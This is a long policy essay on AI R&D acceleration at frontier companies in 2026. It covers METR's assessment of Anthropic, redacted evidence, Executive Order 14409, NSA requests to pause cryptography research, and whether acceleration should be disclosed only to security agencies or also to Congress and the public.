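# Secret AI acceleration shared with national security agencies but hidden from legislatures and the public

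## What AI acceleration is and who can be told about it

AI acceleration is an increase in the pace of AI progress caused by AI systems doing part of the research and engineering. The leading AI companies already use their models this way. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that it is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems and that this speeds up its work.

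A company usually learns of its own AI acceleration before anyone else does, and it has some choice about whom to tell. It may tell the security agencies but not the legislature or the public, an arrangement called executive-only disclosure. The security agencies are the intelligence, defence and related bodies of the executive branch, such as the US National Security Agency (NSA). Defenders of this arrangement worry that rivals and foreign spies would benefit from wider disclosure. Others would brief legislators in secret, and some would tell the public. They fear that if only the company and the executive branch know how fast AI is moving, the two will gain power over everyone else.

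Acceleration, an increase in the speed at which AI models improve, is easy to confuse with automation. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) counts as automation any use of AI in research and development (R&D), whether to choose ideas, design experiments, run them or analyse the results. This ranges from a chatbot that suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that do everything. Automation need not lead to acceleration. AI might write nearly all of a company's code while the experiments still wait for chips. The think tank IFP even allows that full automation might only keep progress at its present rate. The worry about acceleration rests on a feedback loop, in which better models do more of the research and so bring the next models sooner.

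### Why outsiders cannot see it

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) adds that the system must already be doing useful work, which separates internal deployment from development. An internally deployed system often runs with fewer safeguards than the version sold to customers, and the company may let it do things that customers' versions cannot, such as changing experimental code or starting a training run.

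An undisclosed model is one that its developer uses internally before outsiders know of it or can use it. According to the America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar*, every leading company has such models, partly because staff need weeks to make a new model refuse harmful requests and to reduce the cost of running it. The institute estimates that, as of early 2026, undisclosed models are about two months ahead of public ones in capability, but it gives no method for the figure, so it is only a rough guide. The institute also thinks the gap is probably widening, because companies have begun to release their strongest models to a restricted group first. If the pace of progress doubles, a two-month lead will contain as much improvement as a four-month lead did before.

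When a company sells a model, users report on it, researchers and competitors probe it, and journalists write about it. Kwon and Casper point out that internal deployment produces none of these signals, so outsiders learn only what the company chooses to release. This affects measurements of acceleration. IFP found that, as of August 2026, Anthropic's own benchmarks suggested a steeper trend since its Mythos models, while independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up. In November the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds its own successors), looked at a chart that included Anthropic's internal models. He wrote that one could still argue from the public models alone for a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but not once the internal models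 were added.

Outsiders have some clues. Chan and colleagues think third parties can estimate a company's researcher headcount and use of computing power from public sources. Employees can also speak up. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees at several companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop ways to pace automated AI development. But IFP notes that the letter gave no specific justification for its premise that full automation was close. Such a warning may be right, but it gives legislators no figure to check.

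### What a report of acceleration would contain

The central figure would be an estimate of the speed-up, which is the current yearly rate of progress divided by the rate in an earlier baseline period. Under Anthropic's safety policy, progress has doubled when one year brings as much as two years would have at the baseline rate. The ratio depends on the baseline and the measure of capability, and a second estimate is needed to separate AI's contribution from that of extra staff or chips. The speed-up also differs from the productivity of individual researchers. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. Outside evaluators who studied the company estimated that the improvement of its models had sped up by a factor of about two.

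A report would also give the share of research that AI does. Code is easy to count. The America First Policy Institute cites Anthropic's figures for the second quarter of 2026, when staff produced eight times as much code per person as the average before 2025, and AI wrote more than 80% of it. AI's role in deciding which experiments are worth running is harder to track, so Chan and colleagues suggest staff surveys, records of how researchers spend their time, and a log of the high-stakes decisions in which AI took part.

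The computing power that the company devotes to its own models also matters, because it limits how many copies of an automated researcher can work at once. Chan and colleagues would add the split of R&D spending between capital and labour, which should shift towards capital as machines replace people.

The last item is the capability of the best internal model, with its benchmark scores and the date staff began using it. The date puts a model the company never released on the same timeline as its released models.

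Chan and colleagues think no single measure is enough, and that some may be too commercially sensitive to share beyond selected recipients such as auditors or key government decision makers. Who can see a report therefore depends partly on what it contains. A bare ratio reveals little, but an analysis of what is holding research back could save a competitor months.

### What Anthropic published and what it withheld

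The fullest public evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, Anthropic gave METR's researchers benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with staff. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models.

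Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team. In the main benchmark analysis, scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A slow period before late 2025 may also make the later acceleration look larger than it was.

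METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October. On a simple reading, AI had by then raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level, and other causes accounted for the rest of the increase. The effect is large if the estimate is right, but it applies to tasks with a clear specification and a gradable result, and nobody yet knows how far it carries over to open-ended work.

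Readers cannot check much of this. According to the redaction summary in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions included forecasts for future models and, according to Mowshowitz, the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential details that might help rival developers speed up. METR recorded this reason without endorsing it, and Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. The reason is plausible, since methods for faster research would be very valuable to a rival, but it is a commercial one, and Anthropic itself decided which details it covered.

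Anthropic had earlier given the public less detail about AI acceleration than it gave METR. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2. It said the true figure could plausibly be higher, but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement that the factor was less than 2 was accurate, but it gave the public a poorer idea of how close the company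 was to that threshold.

That threshold comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's own safety rules. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic can meet it in two ways. The first is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is to observe or expect a doubling in the pace of progress, provided that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and that the trend seems likely to bring still greater acceleration.

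Anthropic revised its statements on acceleration twice in about two weeks, in the prospectus it had to file before selling shares to the public. On October 26 it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it said it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ..." rather than on anything it had observed in current models. It did not name the future models or say how much acceleration it expected from them. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

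The secrecy is partial. Anyone can read the ratio and the threshold statement, but hardly anyone outside the company can read the evidence behind them. Even these disclosures depended largely on Anthropic inviting METR in and preparing to list its shares, since a company that stays private doesn't file a prospectus. Chan and Huamani observe that details about the technology and its risks have come mainly from the AI companies, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves. A competitor with the same speed-up but less willingness to discuss it might have told the public nothing.

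### The possible audiences

From the narrowest to the widest, the people who might receive a report of acceleration are:

1. Nobody outside the company.
2. The security agencies.
3. A few legislators. In the United States these would probably be the Gang of Eight, the party leaders of both chambers and the heads of both intelligence committees.
4. Full committees, such as the Senate and House intelligence committees, which oversee the intelligence agencies and may receive classified information.
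5. The whole legislature, in a closed session or through a document that members read in a secure room.
6. The public.

Legislative notification is a duty to inform the third, fourth or fifth audience on the list, or to inform the legislature openly. The list doesn't include some recipients, such as METR and state authorities. California and New York have passed laws under which developers submit confidential summaries of the risks from internal use to state authorities.

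Two kinds of secrecy separate these audiences. The first is company confidentiality, which separates the first audience from all the others. The company owns the information, protects it through trade-secret law and contracts with staff, and can waive that protection for anyone it chooses. The second is classification, which government officials impose when they judge that releasing information would damage national security. Only people with authorised access may then see the information, which excludes the public. Members of Congress can receive classified material by virtue of their office, but the executive may try to limit an especially sensitive briefing to a handful of them, which would separate the third audience from the fourth and fifth.

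A speed-up figure in a company's own files, however sensitive, can generally be classified only after it comes under the government's control, for instance through a classified contract or an agency's own assessment. The tests that agencies are developing under Executive Order 14409, a June 2026 order on voluntary government access to new models, are classified from the start. The same fact can therefore be both a company secret and classified. A company may be free to publish its own estimate even when an official who read it in a classified assessment is not allowed to repeat it. A legislator who wants to know may face secrecy from the company, the agency or both.

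## What AI companies and US agencies shared in secret in 2026

In 2026 the leading AI companies told the US government a good deal about their models that they did not tell the public. Most of what has since become known concerns hacking and code-breaking, and very little concerns AI acceleration. These events are still the best available guide to whom a company tells first when it finds something alarming in its own models.

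### Briefings to Congress and the Mythos tests

In April, Anthropic was holding back its Mythos Preview model because it could quickly find and exploit serious security flaws. OpenAI had chosen a tiered release for GPT-5.4-Cyber. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*, the two companies briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee in separate classified sessions on the same day. They discussed their newest models, the danger to critical infrastructure, and a memo in which the White House accused China of copying American models on an industrial scale. OpenAI said it had also briefed other House and Senate committees that week, and the White House. Anthropic said it regularly briefed congressional staff on what its models could do and what that meant for national security.

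Congress therefore had some access in the spring, but the arrangement was informal. A committee aide called it "proactive engagement", and nobody involved mentioned a legal duty to inform the committee. The sessions were for staff, and Axios did not learn which other committees OpenAI had visited. Another briefing that month, on models manipulated to bypass their safeguards, alarmed the members who attended. One of them, Representative Andy Ogles, said Congress was "light years behind".

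US intelligence agencies learned more, because they could try Mythos themselves. Anthropic had set up Project Glasswing to let selected organisations use the model to secure important software, and through it the agencies tested Mythos on highly secure government computer systems. The public heard about this on June 11, when Senator Mark Warner told a Banking Committee hearing that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, attributing the information to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA. Later in June, an unnamed official told the Associated Press that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time (*Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

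Finding a flaw is very different from breaking in, and outsiders can't tell which version is right. Warner is vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee and therefore a member of the Gang of Eight, so at least one of the eight had heard about the tests, from the agency rather than the company. It is not clear whether Rudd told the others. The public received only one sentence from a senator and, later, a partial correction from an anonymous source.

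### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, nine days before Warner spoke. The Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

Section 1 sets a policy of promoting AI innovation without "overly burdensome regulation" while dealing with new security risks. Section 2 gives agencies 30 days for most of its tasks, which mainly involve defending government computer systems. It also creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse where agencies and companies can share information about software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs.

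Section 3, which covers new models, gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting other officials, such as the National Cyber Director and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

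The same section calls for a voluntary framework under which a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to other trusted partners;
- help the government choose those partners, who receive the model early.

Section 3 ends with a statement that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI for computer crime, and Section 5 contains standard legal provisions.

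The order does not require the executive branch to tell Congress where it set the threshold, which models the NSA has designated, which companies gave access, or what the tests found, nor does it require anyone else to report to Congress. Other laws may require some of this disclosure.

The scheme is only partly voluntary. In Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, pointed out that a company can decline to hand over its model but cannot decline the label, which depends on a benchmark it can neither see nor contest. The companies did get favorable terms on access. Trump rejected an earlier draft that allowed the government 90 days, hours before a planned signing ceremony, saying he did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

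The order is also poorly suited to detecting acceleration. Its threshold depends on cyber capability, so a model that greatly sped up AI research but was unremarkable at hacking would not meet it, though in practice a model that good at programming would probably be good at hacking too. Timing is a bigger problem, because the 30 days are counted back from a planned release, and a model that a company keeps for its own research has no release date. The company could ask whether such a model was covered, but only voluntarily.

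*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the Congressional Research Service on July 9, adds little to the published text of the order. It notes that the order does not define a covered frontier model, and it warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or officials draw the criteria too narrowly. It also describes National Security Presidential Memorandum-11 of June 5, which tells security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff and directs several of them to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service thought this work could include information sharing and joint research. This route is broader than the order's because it is not limited to models above a cyber threshold.

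### The unpublished framework

A White House official told Semafor that the voluntary framework was complete by its August 1 deadline. On August 4 the administration presented it to companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Even the largest developers had not seen the details before that day.

Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to make the framework public. Her sources described the document at the meeting as a draft, and she could not establish whether it was final. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to governing such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules". Semafor noted that companies that were not invited might have to decide whether to join the scheme without knowing its details.

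The government has a good reason to classify the benchmark. A developer who knew the tests could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which capabilities the NSA feared most. Those concerns apply much less to the procedures around the tests, such as how long the government keeps a model and who else may use it. Forlini could not determine whether the administration was protecting national security, avoiding outside criticism or doing something else. Neither she nor Semafor reported whether any legislator had received a copy.

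Secrecy about test results predates the framework. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service, those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing. The executive could therefore stop publishing assessments without breaking the agreements.

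Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs a White House Task Force for Super Intelligence. Two senators addressed him by that title in a letter announced in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. The task force's name matches Trump's move on September 29 to rename artificial intelligence "super intelligence", which Gatz (2026) reported in *Warner Warns AI Risks 'No Longer Theoretical'*. Clayton also oversees the NSA, which decides which models are covered and conducts secret assessments.

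### The encryption episode

Encryption protects bank transactions and private messages with mathematical problems that nobody can solve in a useful amount of time. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of this mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies told the government months before the public learned of it.

The fullest account is *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), an Axios article of December 6. The Trump administration and the companies had been talking privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China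 might steal the work.

The administration then asked the companies to pause. The reports agree on the request but not on the details, and all of them rely on unnamed sources:

- The New York Times reported on December 3 that the NSA had made the request to OpenAI and Anthropic in recent weeks. As Faisal (2026) recounts in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with it.
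- Reuters reported on December 6 that Google had paused as well. In its story, which ran as Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's had come to a near standstill in November.
- VandeHei thought it unclear whether all the companies had complied.

If the October date is right, the NSA was influencing what a private company researched for well over a month before any official told the public there was a problem.

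On November 30, Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical attack on two post-quantum standards, newer forms of encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Independent cryptographers judged that the attack required far too many resources to pose a threat, as Sabin (2026) reported in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*. The companies later said that the weaknesses they had secretly reported to the government were different ones, which did not affect the post-quantum standards. So for a few days, people were debating the security of post-quantum encryption while the government was worried about older encryption.

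On December 2 the NSA issued a public warning urging an immediate move to stronger encryption. It said leading AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some cryptographic systems in current use, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). Sabin noted that the agency did not name the companies or the algorithms. The warning came sooner than even the companies had expected.

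Political Wire's *Eight Tech Giants Make Urgent AI Encryption Warning* (2026) reports that eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Microsoft and Oracle, joined the warning after private briefings. "Yes, we were briefed on something", said Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive. Telling these companies early made sense because they run much of the infrastructure that needs repair. But anyone who knew in advance could also have profited, since the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply after the warning. There is no report that anyone did.

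On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) published a joint statement saying that they had reported the weaknesses promptly and had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". They wrote that the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and that the remedy was to move to the post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. They planned to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. They withheld their methods, which protects people whose encryption is still weak. They also withheld the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders cannot work out how long the secret lasted or check that the companies were as prompt as they say.

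The companies did not mention a pause. They defended testing models' code-breaking abilities as good practice and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more accommodating on a podcast the next day. According to Geo News, he said the government was right to decide how such work was done and "who sees what when".

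Reuters' sources said the NSA was considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work at AI companies and give the agency a first look at any significant code-breaking result. Reuters could not determine whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them. A first-look rule would turn the companies' voluntary reports into a duty to tell a security agency before anyone else. One source said that non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work if it were classified.

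VandeHei claimed more broadly that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them. He also wrote that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", which he did not name. He compared this to a secret regulatory regime, although he approved of how the government and the companies had handled the encryption problem. In the one public case, an export-control directive in June led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 temporarily. If there were others, the government has been secretly using a power that the executive order says it does not create.

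On December 8, the NSA responded that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", but was helping to protect the companies from foreign spies (*US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, The Straits Times, 2026). As DiMolfetta (2026) observed in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, the agency did not say whether it had asked the companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. An agency could halt work in one field and still believe that it was not slowing technology as a whole, so the statement does not refute the reports of a pause.

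### Did the intelligence committees know?

It is not publicly known whether the intelligence committees or the Gang of Eight heard about the encryption findings before December 2. VandeHei names the NSA and CAISI as the recipients and does not mention Congress. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote only that they had told "the US government".

This silence is weak evidence that Congress was left out. A classified briefing may leave no public trace, and the members who attend cannot freely discuss it. Earlier in the year, the companies had briefed committee staff about their models and the head of the NSA had spoken to Warner about Mythos, so either could have informed Congress again. But nothing in the executive order required anyone to do so. Outsiders and legislators who were not invited to a briefing cannot tell whether the executive told a few members of Congress or none.

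### What was shared about acceleration itself

None of these accounts describes a company giving an agency an estimate of AI acceleration, a figure for the share of research done by AI, or an analysis of what was slowing its research, though such a report may exist. The Congressional Research Service thought that work with industry under the June memorandum could include information sharing, and a company might pass on such figures that way.

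The closest item on record is the companies' message that progress on code-breaking mathematics was much faster than expected. The message was about one application of AI, not the pace of AI development itself. A sudden advance in mathematics might result from AI acceleration, extra computing power, or a decision to work harder on the problem. An official who heard the message would have had reason to ask about acceleration, but could not have told from the message alone whether it was happening.

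If the NSA tests successive models before release, it can see whether their scores are rising faster over time. The tests would measure only cyber capability, and the agency would still need the company's internal records to work out how much of any change was due to AI.

Anthropic, at least, told the public more about acceleration than about encryption. It was giving METR internal data the same autumn that its cryptography work was reportedly on hold, and in November it announced that it had met its acceleration threshold, while the weaknesses in encryption were still secret. The events of 2026 therefore don't prove that AI acceleration was disclosed only to the executive branch, but the encryption episode gives some idea of how that could happen.

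The comparison is limited because the government could not keep the encryption problem secret indefinitely. Fixing it required thousands of organisations to replace their software, and they would not do so without a warning. A speed-up in AI research requires no such fix, so a company and an agency that wanted to keep it secret would face no similar pressure to tell anyone else.

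## The case for telling only the security agencies

Nobody seems to have published a full case for executive-only disclosure of AI acceleration. Its premises turn up separately, in arguments about stolen models, leaks and technology races. Put together, they run as follows:

1. Acceleration matters to national security as soon as it happens, whether or not the company releases anything.
2. Foreign and commercial rivals would gain from knowing how large it is or what causes it.
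3. The security agencies have cleared staff and can act quickly.
4. Every further recipient makes a leak more likely.
5. Early publicity could cause panic or make rivals race harder.

If all of this holds, a company that finds its research speeding up should tell only the agencies. The president, who largely controls access to classified information, can then decide who else needs to know.

However, the argument covers hiding both the methods a company uses to speed up research with AI and the fact and size of the speedup. Most of the premises justify hiding the methods far better than hiding the speedup.

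### The America First Policy Institute's proposals

The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* (July 2026) is the closest thing to a published defence of the first premise. It argues that a model's security implications begin when a company trains it rather than when the company releases it. The government cannot see undisclosed models, and some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, have never released a model. The export controls of June 2026 named Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so they did not cover any successor already running inside Anthropic.

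The institute also worries about misuse by company staff, and suggests that perhaps half of the researchers at top AI companies are unvetted Chinese nationals. That figure seems imprecise. The institute's director of AI policy, Mahmood (2026), used a different measure in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, telling a House committee that about 38% of top AI researchers at American labs and research institutions took their first degree in China.

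The institute's best argument is that if a foreign government stole an undisclosed model that American agencies had never seen, it would have better hacking tools than the people defending American infrastructure. The institute is writing about models, not the pace of research, but the argument also applies to acceleration, because the faster a company improves its internal models, the further they can get ahead of the models defenders know about.

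The institute offers three options:

- **Extend the voluntary framework.** Officials would interpret Executive Order 14409 as giving the government access to a model under development as soon as it matches or beats the best one the company already has.
- **Require access.** The president would oblige top companies to submit such models to the NSA, the Treasury and other agencies if they were covered frontier models or likely to be.
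- **Require periodic reports.** Companies would report, perhaps monthly, to the NSA, the Treasury, CAISI and other offices. The reports could include benchmark scores, the computing power devoted to undisclosed models, and security weaknesses. A voluntary version is also possible.

Of the three options, the reports come closest to disclosing acceleration. Monthly scores would show an agency how fast a company's models were improving, and the computing figures would help it judge why, but officials would have to ask separately how much of the research AI was doing. All three options keep the order's cyber benchmark as the threshold, so they share the order's weakness at detecting acceleration.

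None of the options mentions Congress. The president or his officials could carry out each one alone, and every recipient the institute names is in the executive branch. But the institute does not argue for excluding Congress, and elsewhere it has asked legislators to do more. Mahmood told the House committee that Congress had "a key role to play". He suggested that it protect whistleblowers, because some security researchers at AI companies complain that their employers discourage them from telling policymakers about serious weaknesses. A month earlier, *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026) had called for further action by both Congress and executive agencies.

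### What a rival could use

In testimony, Mahmood distinguishes between two things a spy might steal, model weights and trade secrets. Model weights are the numbers that define a trained model, and anyone who has them can run a copy at once. Trade secrets, such as training methods and ways of processing data, take more work to exploit but are harder to protect, because so many engineers need them. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing more than 2,000 pages of AI trade secrets, including some about running Google's AI data centres. Mahmood thinks thefts like this could save Chinese developers years of research.

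Methods for accelerating research would be an especially valuable trade secret, since they would speed up the thief's own research. The American lead is also short. Mahmood puts it at about seven months, and The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece, cites estimates of seven to ten. A column in Semafor makes a similar case for keeping offensive cyber capabilities and defences private. This is a strong argument for hiding methods from almost everyone, including legislators, since few of them would need the details of a training technique to judge whether the pace of research was a public concern.

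A speed-up figure is different, because nobody can use the number 1.9 to train a model. Anthropic withheld most of the evidence behind METR's assessment but let METR publish the conclusion that the rate of progress had roughly doubled. Anthropic had more to lose than anyone from helping its competitors, and it evidently thought publishing the rate would do it little harm, though an upcoming share sale may have given it other reasons to publish.

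The bare fact that AI is speeding up research can still be useful to a rival, because knowing that something is possible is a reason to try it. OpenAI has said that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. A foreign intelligence service might also use published speed-ups to decide which company to steal from. However, the leading companies already say publicly that they are automating research. OpenAI, for example, aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. No serious competitor would be surprised that AI can speed up AI research, though the size of the effect might surprise some.

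*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) proposes a method for deciding what government AI safety institutes (AISIs) should tell their counterparts abroad. Officials would ask whether the information is proprietary, whether a leak would advance AI capabilities or harm national security, and whether sharing it would build trust or competence. The same questions can help decide who should be told about secret AI acceleration. By these tests, an analysis of research bottlenecks should go to very few people, while a rounded speed-up figure could go to many more. Figures for computing power and forecasts of future models fall in between and would need case-by-case decisions.

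### Publicity and the race

The best argument for hiding the rate of AI progress itself is that rivals who learn of it may race harder. This argument goes back at least to *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each tempted to skimp on safety. In the model, the danger grew as the teams learned more about one another's capabilities.

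*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* qualifies that result. Teams compete less when they learn they are far apart, but may cut corners to win when they learn they are close. Public knowledge of capabilities makes disaster more likely than private knowledge only if the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance greatly improves the odds of winning. In less decisive races, openness does more good than harm. A defender of secrecy could answer that acceleration makes the race more decisive, since a company slightly ahead can use its better models to extend its lead. The strength of this argument depends on how much better models speed up further development, which is still uncertain.

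Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, gives secrecy more direct support. In this model a laboratory finds a dangerous capability and chooses whether to warn people. The warning proves only that the danger is real. But advanced laboratories make such findings more often, so a competitor infers that the laboratory may be ahead and decides whether to bring forward its own research. It will do so if it thinks the probability that the laboratory is advanced is at least

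u = (c + h − v_L) / (v_H − v_L).

Here v_H is what the competitor gains by hurrying if the laboratory is advanced, v_L is what it gains if not, c is the ordinary downside of hurrying, and h is the extra downside from risk once the danger is confirmed. In Ding's example, v_H is 10, v_L is 0, and c and h are both 3, so the competitor hurries if the probability that the laboratory is advanced is 60% or more.

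When laboratories in the example can only warn publicly, the competitor speeds up after about 61% of warnings. Ding then adds a confidential channel to the people who can defend against the danger. Some advanced laboratories use it, and the competitor speeds up after only about 8% of public warnings. Compared with no warnings, public warnings alone cut the probability of an accident by 0.02 percentage points, and the two channels together cut it by 0.16 points. These numbers are illustrations of the mechanism, not real-world estimates.

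A report of acceleration would probably provoke a rival more than Ding's warnings do, because it describes the laboratory's progress directly. With the same numbers, a competitor certain that the laboratory was advanced would gain 10 − 3 − 3 = 4 by hurrying, even knowing the danger. This is a reason to keep the rate from competitors if they can still contest the lead, though news of an insurmountable lead would discourage them. It is not a reason to tell an agency rather than a committee. The confidential channel works because competitors cannot see it, and a legislator who kept the secret could also receive the report.

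However, hiding capabilities from rivals can make companies less willing to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can each race or pause while safety research advances at a steady rate. If both fear a disaster that would end their profits, they may restrain themselves without government orders. This is harder when each company's internal capabilities stay hidden until deployment, because a company that abandons restraint can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Companies that wanted to slow down together would therefore need some information about each other's progress, which executive-only disclosure would not give them unless the agencies passed it on.

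There is little experimental evidence that hiding a lead makes anybody behave more safely. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a game where an unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 but raised the risk of a setback. Players tended to make the unsafe choice more often when they had fallen behind or when their opponent had just made it. The researchers found these patterns only in exploratory analyses, after the data failed to support their preregistered hypotheses, and the effect of race position was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest models. They also did not vary what players knew about each other, so the experiment did not test the effect of hiding a lead.

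The panic argument is even weaker. Bitcoin fell after the NSA's encryption warning in December, but that warning gave holders a specific reason to sell. A statement that research is moving twice as fast gives most people no such clear reason to panic. Investors might react, and workers might worry about their jobs, but these are ordinary responses to important news. An official who wanted to hide the rate to prevent panic would need to say what harm people would do if they knew it.

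### Leaks and speed

Fear of panic and racing is a reason not to tell the public. It counts against a closed briefing for legislators only if the briefing leaks, so the case for excluding Congress depends heavily on the fourth premise.

Briefing more people makes a leak more likely. If each recipient had an independent 1% chance of leaking, a secret shared with eight people would get out about 8% of the time, and one shared with all 535 members of Congress would almost always get out. But the America First Policy Institute complains that thousands of company employees learn of a new model before the government does. Adding eight legislators to that group changes the odds very little, unless politicians are much more likely to talk. The risk of a leak is a better reason to limit briefings when only a few people in the company hold the information.

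The Trump administration has used the leak argument against Congress, though not about AI. In June 2025 someone leaked an early assessment suggesting that American bombing had damaged Iran's nuclear facilities less than the president claimed. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that the administration planned to respond by sharing less classified information with Congress. An administration source quoted in Axios' *Trump stops sharing* (2025) said that material leaked almost as soon as it was put on the system for sharing intelligence with Congress. Chuck Schumer, the Senate minority leader, asked what Trump was hiding. The administration blamed Congress while the FBI was still investigating the leak.

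The Trump administration made the argument again in January 2026, when American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. "Congress has a tendency to leak," Trump said, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that advance notice would have endangered the mission, and the White House briefed some congressional leaders after it began. An official could easily say the same about AI acceleration, but no prominent figure appears to have done so publicly. The comparison would be weak, because a raid can fail if the target hears of it an hour early, whereas a rise in the pace of research lasts for months.

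The need for speed is a better reason to tell the agencies first than to tell only them. The executive can move fast. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 12, relaxed them for selected partners on June 26, and lifted them from Fable 5 on June 30. Congress could hardly have passed a law in that time, but briefing a committee in the same week would not have delayed any of those steps.

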